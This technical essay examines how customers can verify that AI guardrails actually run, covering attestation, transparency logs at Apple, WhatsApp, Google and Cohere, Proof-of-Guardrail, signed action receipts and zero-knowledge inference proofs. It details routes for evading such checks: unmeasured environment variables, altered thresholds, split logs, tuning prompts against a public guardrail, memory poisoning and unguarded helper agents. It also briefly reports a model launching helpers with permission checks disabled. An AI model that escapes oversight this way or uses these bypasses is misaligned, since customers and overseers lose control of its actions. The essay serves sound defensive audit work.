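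Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the chips and their signatures are still sound and that the flaw is in how protocols use them. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells a different arrangement, in which an enclave first passes remote attestation and then receives a secret that it uses to open connections. Van Lare claims that an impostor running identical software would never get the secret "because it could not attest". That is wrong if the impostor has a genuine processor, because the same software running on it would produce valid evidence, so whoever hands out the secret still has to know which machine is requesting it.

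The IETF's SEAT working group is addressing this problem. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that gives fresh evidence for each connection and binds it to that connection, with researchers analysing the design as the group writes it. The charter also forbids changes to existing TLS messages. This favours producing the report after the handshake and probably rules out the stronger handshake method, which Miladinovic and colleagues describe as modifying one of those messages.

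Sardar and colleagues' draft is their own submission and doesn't represent the IETF's position. In late September 2026, the IETF listed only one document as adopted by the group, a description of goals and use cases. Proposals for reports during and after the handshake were still under discussion. Until the group settles on a standard, a customer has to examine each vendor's method of binding a report to a connection.

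## Public records of server software: Apple and WhatsApp

The customer's program needed the consumer group's reference value, b7e0…, to reject the server running version 3.1. Few customers have such a group to help them, and those who do would need a new reference value after every update. A transparency log lets strangers share the work of establishing these values.

Before each release, the travel company enters the image's measurement in the log and publishes the image. The customer's app sends data only to a server whose remote attestation report contains a measurement from the log. The app can't tell whether b7e0… is good software, but anyone can examine the published image to check.

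Suppose the company wants to push through unapproved payments for one customer, so it builds an image without the payment check. The image's measurement is e913…. If the company leaves this measurement out of the log, the customer's app won't connect. If the company logs the measurement, it has to publish the image, and a researcher may notice that the check is missing. The log can't prevent a bad release, and it deters one only if somebody examines what the company publishes.

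The company can't delete old entries from the log, so the app would keep accepting servers that run version 3.1 even after someone found a serious flaw in it. The app therefore needs an expiry date for each entry or a list of releases to reject.

### One log for everyone, and no special server

The company could evade the app's rule by keeping two logs. It would show researchers one that contains b7e0… and give the targeted customer's app another that also contains e913…. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so a check for deleted entries would pass. To detect this, the app and the researchers have to compare roots, or an independent party has to vouch for a single root that everybody uses.

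A log of measurements also identifies software, not individual machines. Suppose an attacker has broken into one of the company's 1,000 servers and can read its memory while it runs the approved image. If the attacker can steer a chosen customer's requests to that server, one break-in is enough to read them. If the system assigns servers at random, each request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving there. To be fairly sure of getting a particular request, the attacker would have to break into most of the servers, which is much harder to hide. Whoever assigns the servers must therefore not know which customer sent each request.

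### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones, iPads and Macs run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody except the user, including Apple's own staff, can see the data in a request, and that the servers delete it after replying.

Apple logs the measurements of all code that runs on PCC servers. Before sending a request, the user's device checks each server's remote attestation report against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

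Several measures make it hard to steer a particular user's request to a chosen server. The device attaches a single-use credential that shows it is entitled to use the service but doesn't identify the user. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address. Apple's load balancer then selects a small group of servers without receiving information that identifies the user, and only those servers can decrypt the request.

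Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle users' data for almost three months before outsiders could inspect it. Logging a release commits Apple to publishing that exact software eventually, which gives it a reason not to log software that would embarrass it, but this wouldn't help users whose data a bad release handled in its first week.

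Apple publishes all of the finished programs for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) but only some of their source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the released source, which comes under a licence that limits how people may use it. It includes the code that produces and checks remote attestation reports, the code on the user's device that enforces the log rule, and the filter that decides which log messages can leave a server. Researchers have to study the rest as machine code, which is slow. They can identify PCC's software very well, but they can't rebuild most of it from source to confirm its origin. This matters less than it would if the programs were secret, because researchers can examine the same files that the servers run.

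Apple also writes the software that does the check on the device. A user who suspects Apple of dishonesty has to consider whether the phone really enforces the rule, so the published source code for the check is especially valuable.

Apple also provides a Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download a release, start it in a virtual machine and modify it. It runs demonstration models, so it is better suited to studying how PCC handles data than to studying how Apple's production models answer. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack on PCC and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that remote attestation doesn't cover.

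### PCC moves onto Google's servers

Until 2026, PCC ran on chips Apple designed, in Apple's own data centres. On 8 June, Apple announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these are the most demanding requests, including those in which an agent uses tools. The new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

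Apple made two changes to compensate for hardware it doesn't control. It keeps a log of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, so the record now covers machines as well as software. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, remote attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who subverted only one shouldn't be able to forge the evidence.

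Google's engineers add that the two companies built an open-source host stack, the software underneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple still decides which PCC software its devices will trust. Apple also said that the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during the summer preview, so early users could not assume that every published guarantee already applied.

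Apple revised its PCC Security Guide that summer. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a new contents page on 7 July. It lists topics including agents that coordinate tools across several servers, a protocol for a "tool gateway", and settings that can change while a server is running. Anyone verifying a guardrail on PCC would need to know which of those settings Apple can change without a new log entry.

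### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, can't read them, which makes it difficult to offer AI features that run on Meta's servers. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a system that would summarise messages inside enclaves. Meta promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously.

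Meta hired the security company NCC Group to review the summarising service before launch. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's phone sent messages to an enclave called the orchestrator, which passed them to a language model in a second enclave. Another language model in a third enclave, the "Output Guard", then checked whether the summary met Meta's standards. The Output Guard is a guardrail in the same sense as the travel company's G, so WhatsApp is a rare example of a developer putting one inside a publicly logged system.

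The phone verified only the orchestrator, and the orchestrator verified the enclaves containing the two models. The phone therefore relied on the orchestrator's logged code to reject an Output Guard that wasn't in the log.

Two outside companies act as checks on Meta. Cloudflare keeps the log and signs the hash of each entry, and the phone accepts only software with a valid Cloudflare signature. Fastly runs the relay that hides users' internet addresses from Meta. It also distributes the keys that phones use to encrypt requests to Meta's gateway. In the version that NCC Group first examined, Meta distributed those keys itself, so it could have given one user a unique key to recognise and steer that person's requests.

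### What the Trail of Bits audit found

Trail of Bits, another security company, also audited the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. Most of the eight could have allowed an attacker to undermine the system while the phone's checks still passed.

Two of the flaws involved data that the enclave loaded without measuring it. After the platform took the measurement, the enclave read a file of environment variables, which are short settings that programs read when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, tells Linux to load extra code into a program. A dishonest Meta employee could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server. The measurement would still have matched the log, because the measured software had not changed.

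The other unmeasured data was a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor, which is outside the enclave, supplies them. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read and write the enclave's memory, and the enclave would have accepted the description and given the device that access.

The phone's checks had two more flaws. AMD fixes security holes by updating its processors' firmware, so the phone checked the patch level in the remote attestation report. But compromised firmware can put any patch level in the report. The phone didn't compare the reported level with the one in AMD's certificate for the signing key, which the firmware can't forge. The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave and copied its report and keys could have run a fake server anywhere, for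 as long as they liked.

Nothing tied a report to Meta's own machines either, so an attacker who extracted the keys from another AMD machine could have diverted users to it. The enclaves that ran language models also failed to verify the evidence from their NVIDIA GPUs.

The last two high-severity issues concerned the log. Meta sorts its entries into namespaces, one for each kind of component, but the system didn't enforce them, so an attacker might have been able to pass off one logged component as another. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave images, so they couldn't confirm that an image was built from the source code Meta said it was. Trail of Bits rated this problem as severe as the flaws that could expose messages.

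### What Meta fixed

Before the launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight unresolved, all of them low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each.

According to Trail of Bits, Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables can contain and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. A new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, verifies the ACPI tables, and tampering with them changes the measurement. The phone compares the patch level with AMD's certificate, and each report includes a nonce from the phone's connection. Sardar's group later showed that this nonce doesn't prevent relay attacks. Meta also logs the identities of its authorised machines. This keeps out processors that Meta hasn't authorised, but it can't protect users from Meta itself, which writes the list.

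Reproducibility was harder. Trail of Bits reported progress but said that full reproducibility was still difficult to achieve.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One of the most serious, which Meta fixed, was that phones accepted Cloudflare's signature on any image, however old, so an attacker could have kept using a version with known vulnerabilities.

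The two audits didn't fully agree. NCC Group read the source code and found no way to use people's messages for other purposes, but the LD_PRELOAD flaw would have allowed that. Meta was still changing the code, so the companies may have examined different versions. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason to let more people examine the software, since either report alone would have been incomplete.

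### The WhatsApp log in October 2026

Meta updated its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), on 20 October 2026. According to the updated paper, the phone now accepts each component only from the right namespace, and an enclave shuts down if its GPU fails verification. Entries for the enclave's base image expire after weeks, and those for language models expire after months. Phones also check a list of withdrawn releases, which Meta publishes every three hours.

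The log is weaker than Apple's. A footnote describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party" that is not based on a hash tree. Outsiders therefore can't use a saved root to prove that Cloudflare has removed nothing, though they can keep copies of the entries and compare them later. Phones also treat Cloudflare's signature as proof that an entry is public, so they would accept a hash that Cloudflare signed but never published. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to collusion is the damage to their reputations if someone found out.

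Users can help detect hidden entries. WhatsApp can produce a report of a person's requests that includes the remote attestation evidence, Cloudflare's signature and the signature's serial number, which goes up by one each time Cloudflare signs. If a user's report contained signature 5,012 but the public record went straight from 5,011 to 5,013, the user would have evidence of a hidden entry that Cloudflare could not easily explain away. These reports are off by default, however, so an attacker could target someone who had never turned them on.

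Meta releases its programs to "eligible researchers", whereas Apple publishes its own for anyone. Meta may hold a release back, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that another company hasn't yet announced. Because Meta replaces the enclave's base image every week, a delayed image could expire before any researcher saw it. Meta also says that researchers can "reproduce their role" in an environment close to the real one, so they can run the programs but may not be able to rebuild them from source. NCC Group had concluded that fully verifiable transparency would need open source code and reproducible builds for everything, and Meta is still far from meeting that standard.

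Some data leaves the protected system by design. If a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, a model in the enclave can write a web search, which goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta limits the model to five searches per prompt and 100 characters per search, and shows the user what the model sent. The log can show which software wrote the search, but not what happens to it afterwards. The same limit applies to any agent that calls an outside tool.

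### Inputs outside the measurement

The environment variables and the ACPI tables had the same problem. A program's behaviour depends on its code and on everything the code reads, but the measurement covered only part of that. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure each input or have the program check it as if an attacker had written it.

Treating an input as hostile can protect privacy but is often not enough for a guardrail. Suppose the travel company's image reads a variable that sets the largest payment G will allow without the customer's approval. The limit in the public description is zero. An employee changes the variable to 10000 and restarts the server. The new value contains only digits, so a filter like Meta's would accept it, and the measurement would still be b7e0…. G would run on every booking but let nearly all unapproved payments through.

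Unlike malicious code, which looks wrong wherever it appears, a bad threshold looks like any other number. A developer who makes claims about a guardrail therefore has to measure its settings, or log them separately and have the enclave refuse any that aren't in the log.

### Google's and Cohere's systems

Google's equivalent of PCC, Private AI Compute, also includes a guardrail. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Enclaves called AI Safety Modules check each response against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material. Google publishes the hashes of the server programs before they handle any traffic.

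But at the time of the review, users' phones didn't check those hashes. An internal Google service called Borg Prime verified the enclaves, and the phone trusted a Google key that depended on Borg Prime's approval. This gives good protection against a rogue employee but little against Google itself, and Anderson and colleagues say that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. Only auditors whom Google admitted to its internal systems could match the running programs to the log, and even they couldn't easily tell whether some security settings weren't covered by the log. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* describes the outside audit of its design as a first step, with more independent verification to follow.

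Cohere's hosting service, Model Vault, is closer to Apple's approach. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that a program at the customer's site sends data only if the server's measurements match an approved policy. The policy covers start-up settings and the list of containers that may run. For AMD machines, Cohere signs each version of the policy and enters it in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Security teams can compare the policy with the log, but this check is optional, and a customer who never does it is trusting Cohere to have approved the right software.

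Cohere also warns customers not to rely on the green shield in its web app. The shield indicates that a deployment has passed verification, but that result isn't tied to the customer's own connection.

### What a guardrail log would have to contain

Apple, Meta, Google and Cohere built these systems mainly to support privacy claims, for which they only need to show that the software can't leak or keep data. A claim that a guardrail checks every response depends on more components, and someone can weaken the guardrail by changing any one of them.

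| What to log | What an unlogged change could do | WhatsApp's record in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail program | Bring back an old version or add code | Hashes of all programs, with the files available to eligible researchers |
| The guardrail model's weights | Substitute a weaker model | Hashes only |
| System prompts | Alter the model's instructions | Hashes only |
| Thresholds and switches | Leave the filter on but stop it blocking anything | A namespace for the thresholds of "integrity checks" |
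| Routing rules, including what happens if the guardrail is too slow | Let some responses skip the guardrail | Covered if the rules are in the orchestrator's logged code |
| Tool permissions | Give an agent a new way to act | No separate namespace |

WhatsApp therefore already logs its system prompts, but only as hashes. Before the launch, Trail of Bits found that the check on such private files could fail without raising an alarm, and rated the issue low-severity. Meta's current white paper says that an enclave loads a prompt only after verifying it against the log. Meta doesn't define "integrity checks", but it normally uses "integrity" to mean enforcing its content rules, so that namespace probably contains guardrail settings.

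The hashes don't reveal the prompts' text, but NCC Group read the prompts in 2025 and judged them suitable for their purpose. If an auditor published the hashes of the prompts it had read, anyone could check whether WhatsApp was still using those prompts.

Hashing hides a long prompt well, but an outsider can easily work out a filter's threshold from its hash. If the threshold is a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, the outsider can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. A developer who needs to keep the threshold secret can append a long random number to it before hashing, and give both numbers to an auditor.

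If xAI had recorded Grok's prompts in a log of this kind, and X's app had refused replies from any server using an unlogged prompt, the unauthorised edit of May 2025 would have stopped Grok from replying until somebody logged the new prompt. The July failure would have been harder to prevent because it involved old instructions. If xAI had logged them when they were first in use, the app would have accepted them again unless the entry had expired or xAI had withdrawn it. The log would also have had to cover the upstream code that supplied them. Outsiders could have seen from hashes alone on 7 July that Grok's instructions had changed, but they would have needed the full text to read the line that xAI later blamed.

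## Proving that a guardrail ran on an agent's response

A transparency log lists the versions of guardrail G that a server may run, and remote attestation shows which version a server loaded. But a customer may want to know whether G checked a particular reply, such as a message confirming a flight. To address this, Proof-of-Guardrail, which Jin and colleagues released in March 2026, runs the guardrail in an enclave and can give the customer a signed document for each reply.

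### A public wrapper around a private agent

Developers usually want to keep an agent's prompts secret, so they can't publish the whole image for customers to rebuild. Jin and colleagues therefore split the system into the developer's agent, which stays private, and a public program called the wrapper, which contains the guardrail, its settings and the code that carries messages in and out.

1. The enclave starts with only the wrapper inside, and the platform measures it.
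2. The developer loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. When a customer's message arrives, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. The wrapper hashes the message together with the final reply, and the platform signs this hash along with the measurement.
5. The customer receives the reply and the signed document.

Leaving out minor fields, the signature is

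`Sign_P( m ‖ Hash(x ‖ r) )`

where x is the customer's message, r is the reply, and P and m are, as before, the platform's signing key and the measurement, here of the wrapper alone. After the usual checks on the signature and m, the customer hashes x and r to see whether the result matches the signed hash.

The document doesn't contain the guardrail's verdict, so the customer has to infer it. The signature shows which wrapper ran, and anyone who reads that wrapper's code can see whether the wrapper releases replies before the guardrail has checked them.

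This arrangement lets the developer rewrite the private prompts every hour without publishing a new reference value. But an unauthorised edit, like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025, would leave every proof valid. The guardrail would still check the replies, but customers couldn't tell that the agent's instructions had changed.

### The test with OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues tried the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They ran it in an AWS Nitro enclave. The wrapper included a small server that was OpenClaw's only connection to a language model, so the guardrail could intercept everything that passed between the two. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

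The team first simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the reply 100 times. The verification step caught every change, which shows that the team connected the hashes and signatures correctly. However, nobody in the test tried the more interesting attack of getting past the guardrail from inside the enclave.

The enclave slowed every step:

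| Step | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The delay is tolerable in a chat. The enclave machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server, because Nitro keeps the guardrail's entire software environment in memory, but both were cheap, at about 19 cents and 1 cent an hour.

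On their project page, Jin and colleagues tell users to compare the hash of the application, one of several hashes that Nitro reports. A careful verifier would also compare the hash of the full image, since a modified operating system could interfere with an unmodified guardrail.

### Why a proof of execution isn't a proof of safety

The same experiment measured how well the guardrails worked, which a proof of execution does not show. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

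The 54% comes from a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. A dishonest developer can evade the guardrail more often than those users did, because it is public and the developer can practise against it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a fictional investment adviser whose secret prompt tells it to exaggerate the prospects of its own developer's shares. The developer could run a private copy of the guardrail, try different prompts until the exaggerations got through, and load that prompt into the enclave. Every misleading reply would then come with a valid proof. If the guardrail had a 54% chance of catching each version of a claim, independently of the others, a developer who tried three would have an 84% chance of finding at least one that passed.

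Jin and colleagues recommend that verifiers accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly. Alternatively, an independent auditor could load a secret guardrail into the enclave and publish only its hash. The developer could then no longer practise evading it on a private copy, but could still learn from which replies the live guardrail blocked.

### Tying a reply to a test result

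*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that attaches evidence to each reply, so that a customer can confirm the reply came from a model with a known score on a stated test.

The developer wants to keep the weights secret, while the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. Both therefore check an enclave's measurement before sending the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave hashes the files, runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the hashes and the score. Later, a second enclave loads the developer's model only if its hash matches the one in that statement. For each reply, the second enclave signs a document that links the model's hash, the customer's prompt, the reply and the score.

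The team tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using 500 prompts for each. On one benchmark, the model gave toxic answers to 12 prompts, or 2.4%. With so few toxic answers, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%, so even a signed score needs a margin of error.

The prototype was expensive:

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
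|---|---|---|
| Enclave, on a CPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary server, on a CPU | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary server, on a GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. Schnabl and colleagues describe the prototype as costing 21.7 times as much, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. They expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

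A developer can optionally have an enclave compress a large model, test the compressed version and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that connects the two. The statement shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. In the team's own results, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the full one 58.9%. A customer should require the hash of the tested model to match the hash of the model that replied.

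For the travel company, the useful test would cover G and its settings as well as the model. An auditor could send the agent secret test bookings, some with payments the customer hadn't approved, and publish the share that G stopped. The enclave would have to publish every result, including failures, or the company could repeat the test and show customers only its best score. The company could then change its agent without a new audit of G, and use Proof-of-Guardrail to show that the audited version of G was still checking replies. But the more the agent differed from the one the auditor tested, the less the score would apply.

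### Routes around G inside an agent

A chatbot has one output to check, but an agent also runs programs, stores information and delegates work, and each of these can let it bypass a guardrail. Suppose the travel company puts G 3.2 in a public wrapper, loads its own prompts and software as the private agent, and gives customers signed documents. G could still miss an unapproved payment in several ways even though all of the customer's checks pass.

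The private agent might run code in the enclave, such as a script that reads PDF itineraries. That script could stop G or change its payment limit in memory after the platform takes the measurement. It could also write a reply that G never checked and pass it to the program that requests signatures. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that can't execute. If the company needs private code, it should run that code in a separate enclave and allow only G's process to request signatures.

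The guardrail may also depend on a model outside the enclave. In the OpenClaw test, Llama Guard 3 ran behind a commercial service called OpenRouter. The wrapper's code showed which service it called, but the signed document couldn't show which weights had produced the verdict. If OpenRouter had switched to a weaker classifier, m would have stayed the same. The travel company should run G's classifier in protected hardware and put the hash of its weights in the measured image. Where the main model runs matters less here, because G examines the output whichever model wrote it.

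Tool servers are another problem, since G checks only the request the agent sends. Suppose the agent asks a booking tool to "hold seat 14A", and G allows it because holding a seat is free. If the tool's owner has changed the tool to charge the customer's card, the customer loses money even though G checked the request correctly. The company could require the tool server to provide its own remote attestation, but a simpler fix is to give the tool a credential that can't make payments.

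False or outdated entries in an agent's memory can also cause G to make wrong decisions. An employee with access to the customer database might add a note that "this customer has approved all future payments", or a malicious hotel website might trick the agent into writing one. G would then let the next payment through. Approvals therefore shouldn't be stored as ordinary notes. Instead, the customer's phone could sign each approval, naming the amount and the airline, and G could accept only these signed approvals. The enclave should also sign the rest of the agent's memory and number each version, so that nobody can restore an old copy in which a cancelled booking is still active.

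The main agent may start helper agents, for example to compare hotels in five cities at once. If a helper runs on another server with its own airline connection, its purchases bypass the wrapper. Helpers can escape checks even when the developer is honest. Anthropic reported, for example, that Mythos 5.1 very rarely launched helpers with permission checks disabled. The company should allow only the wrapper to start helpers, and should run G on each one. It should also issue airline credentials only to enclaves with an approved measurement.

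The same purchase might also bypass G through an airline's website or the company's telephone assistant. The best place to check for this is at the airline. If it accepts bookings only with a signature from G's enclave, it will reject purchases from every unguarded route, including ones nobody has thought of. The signature has to cover the exact flight, passenger and price, and work only once. For purchases through a website, the company could keep the card number in a payment service that makes the same check, so that an agent in a browser cannot pay without the signature.

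Finally, the company might not provide a proof every time. In the demonstration by Jin and colleagues on the messaging app Telegram, the agent offers a proof when it classifies a question as important or when the user asks. A dishonest company could answer all other questions from an ordinary server without G. The demonstration also leaves the user's message out of the hash, so the company could reuse a genuine "Yes, you can get a refund" about one ticket to answer a question about another. The customer's app should send a nonce with every message and reject any reply whose proof doesn't cover both the message and the nonce.

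### Signed records of actions

Even if every reply comes with a proof, the proof doesn't list the agent's actions, because the signed hash covers only the message and the final text. Several proposals from 2026 would add a signed record of each action. How much a customer can learn from such a record depends mainly on who holds the signing key.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The language model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a tool call that never took place. This helps a company catch its model's fabrications, but it doesn't protect customers from the company, which holds the key. The same secret key is used to create and check receipts, so anyone able to check them could also forge them.

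The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) sets out what a receipt should contain, including the person the agent was acting for, the rule that applied, the decision and the outcome. It requires receipts for denied and postponed actions as well as permitted ones. This is sensible for a guardrail, because a month of receipts showing thousands of approved payments and no refusals would be a reason to ask whether G was blocking anything.

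*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a transparency log. In tests, the system rejected all three types of tampering tried. It recorded every expected model call and tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence expected from the ten test scenarios, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

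*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs the receipt. When the travel agent buys a ticket, the airline would record the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the result and the time. The airline would encrypt this record so that only the agent's owner could read it. It would then sign the encrypted record and publish it in a transparency log. The owner finds the receipt by searching for a hash of the authorisation token that the agent presented. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, so computing time is not an obstacle.

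Figuera compares Sello with seven other schemes and rates it as the only one in which the receiving service signs. That rating seems unfair to Signet, one of the seven, because Figuera also writes that Signet's tool servers sign responses with their own keys. In most of the others, though, the agent or its operator holds the key.

An airline's receipt shows that a purchase took place but not whether G approved it. If G's enclave signs each approval and the airline signs each purchase, an auditor can match the two sets of records. A purchase without a matching approval reveals a route around G. The auditor also gets the list of bookings from the airline instead of the travel company, which solves the earlier problem of a company leaving its telephone bookings out of the sample.

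To match the records, the auditor has to recognise the same purchase in two formats. Wang's CAVA converts each action into a standard description, with fields for the tool, the operation and the target, and hashes the description. A ticket bought through a booking tool and the same ticket bought in a browser should get the same hash. Wang reports that this worked on 384 variations of 96 actions, but Wang also wrote the test. The software that interprets real company systems is a commercial product whose code is private, and a mistake in it could give two different purchases the same hash.

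Sello also has gaps. An airline could collude with the travel company. A log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check. If the telephone assistant used a different authorisation token, a customer searching for the usual one wouldn't find the assistant's purchases. The biggest obstacle is that airlines have little reason to issue receipts, and in May 2026 Figuera put adoption at zero.

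### Zero-knowledge proofs

Remote attestation requires trusting a hardware or cloud company, and signed records require trusting whoever holds the key. A cryptographic proof of inference requires neither. The developer publishes a hash of a model's weights, and later proves that a model whose weights match the hash produced a given output from a given input. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

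Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A small example shows how someone can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where

`A = [1 2; 3 4]   B = [5 6; 7 8]   C = [19 22; 43 50]`

and the semicolons separate rows. The verifier chooses two random numbers, say 2 and 5. Multiplying B by them gives 40 and 54, and multiplying A by that result gives 148 and 336. Multiplying C by 2 and 5 also gives 148 and 336, so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last number would have been 341. For matrices with thousands of rows, this check takes far less work than the multiplication.

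The developer must commit to C before learning the random numbers, or it could choose a false C that passes. Proof systems usually make the developer hash its work first and then calculate the random numbers from the hash. They also apply similar checks to a model's other operations, and the verifier doesn't need the weights.

These proofs work with whole numbers, but language models normally use decimals, which computers round in slightly different ways. Imitating that rounding could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, according to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026), so developers convert the model to whole numbers, which changes its answers slightly. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, found that the converted version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a company serves the original model but generates the proof from the converted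 one, the proof is about a model the customer didn't use.

Proving inference has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured how long an older system, zkLLM, took to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, which was 388 seconds. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick's leaderboard version differed from the one people could download. With a proof of this kind, LMArena could have checked whether the two had the same weights.

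| System | Model | Proving speed | What the proof checks | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | One run of the model | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | One token by default | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | Every token of the reply, and how the model chose it | No |

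Without a GPU, proving is still slow even for tiny models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

The overhead is large on a GPU as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Its speed of 111 tokens per second depends on proving 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, which takes nearly four minutes. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same converted model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg warns that Sable's proofs leak information, and that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

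Some researchers reduce the overhead by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to a run of the same 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof has to disclose some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model, though only once at that size. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) checks random pieces of the computation that a company's servers actually perform, so it doesn't need a converted model.

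Sampling is good at catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, since nearly every piece of the computation will be wrong. It is much worse at detecting tampering with a safeguard, which may require changing only one word, such as turning "I won't pay without your approval" into "I will pay without your approval". Under Song's default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song also gives stricter settings, but reducing the tolerated share to a tenth of the tokens makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

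For G, a full proof of a small classifier is more promising than a proof of everything the agent writes. A classifier's verdict can be a single token, such as "safe", so FlashProve's default of checking one token could be enough. The proof would show that G's model gave that verdict on that text. It wouldn't show that the surrounding software acted on the verdict. It also wouldn't show that the text was the booking the airline received, so the airline would still have to compare them, as it would with a signature from an enclave.

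Customers can't wait a minute and a half for every booking, but the company could prove a sample of them afterwards. It would first publish a hash of each of G's inputs and verdicts, so that it couldn't alter them later. Customers or an auditor would then choose which bookings it had to prove. At Sable's price for a long request, proving one booking in a hundred would add less than a tenth of a cent to the average cost of a booking.

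## When the party being checked controls the hardware

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly for customers who run their own software on somebody else's computers. For example, a hospital that rents a server for patient records might worry that the cloud company's staff or an intruder could read them. The hospital has no reason to fake the server's evidence, because it would only be deceiving itself.

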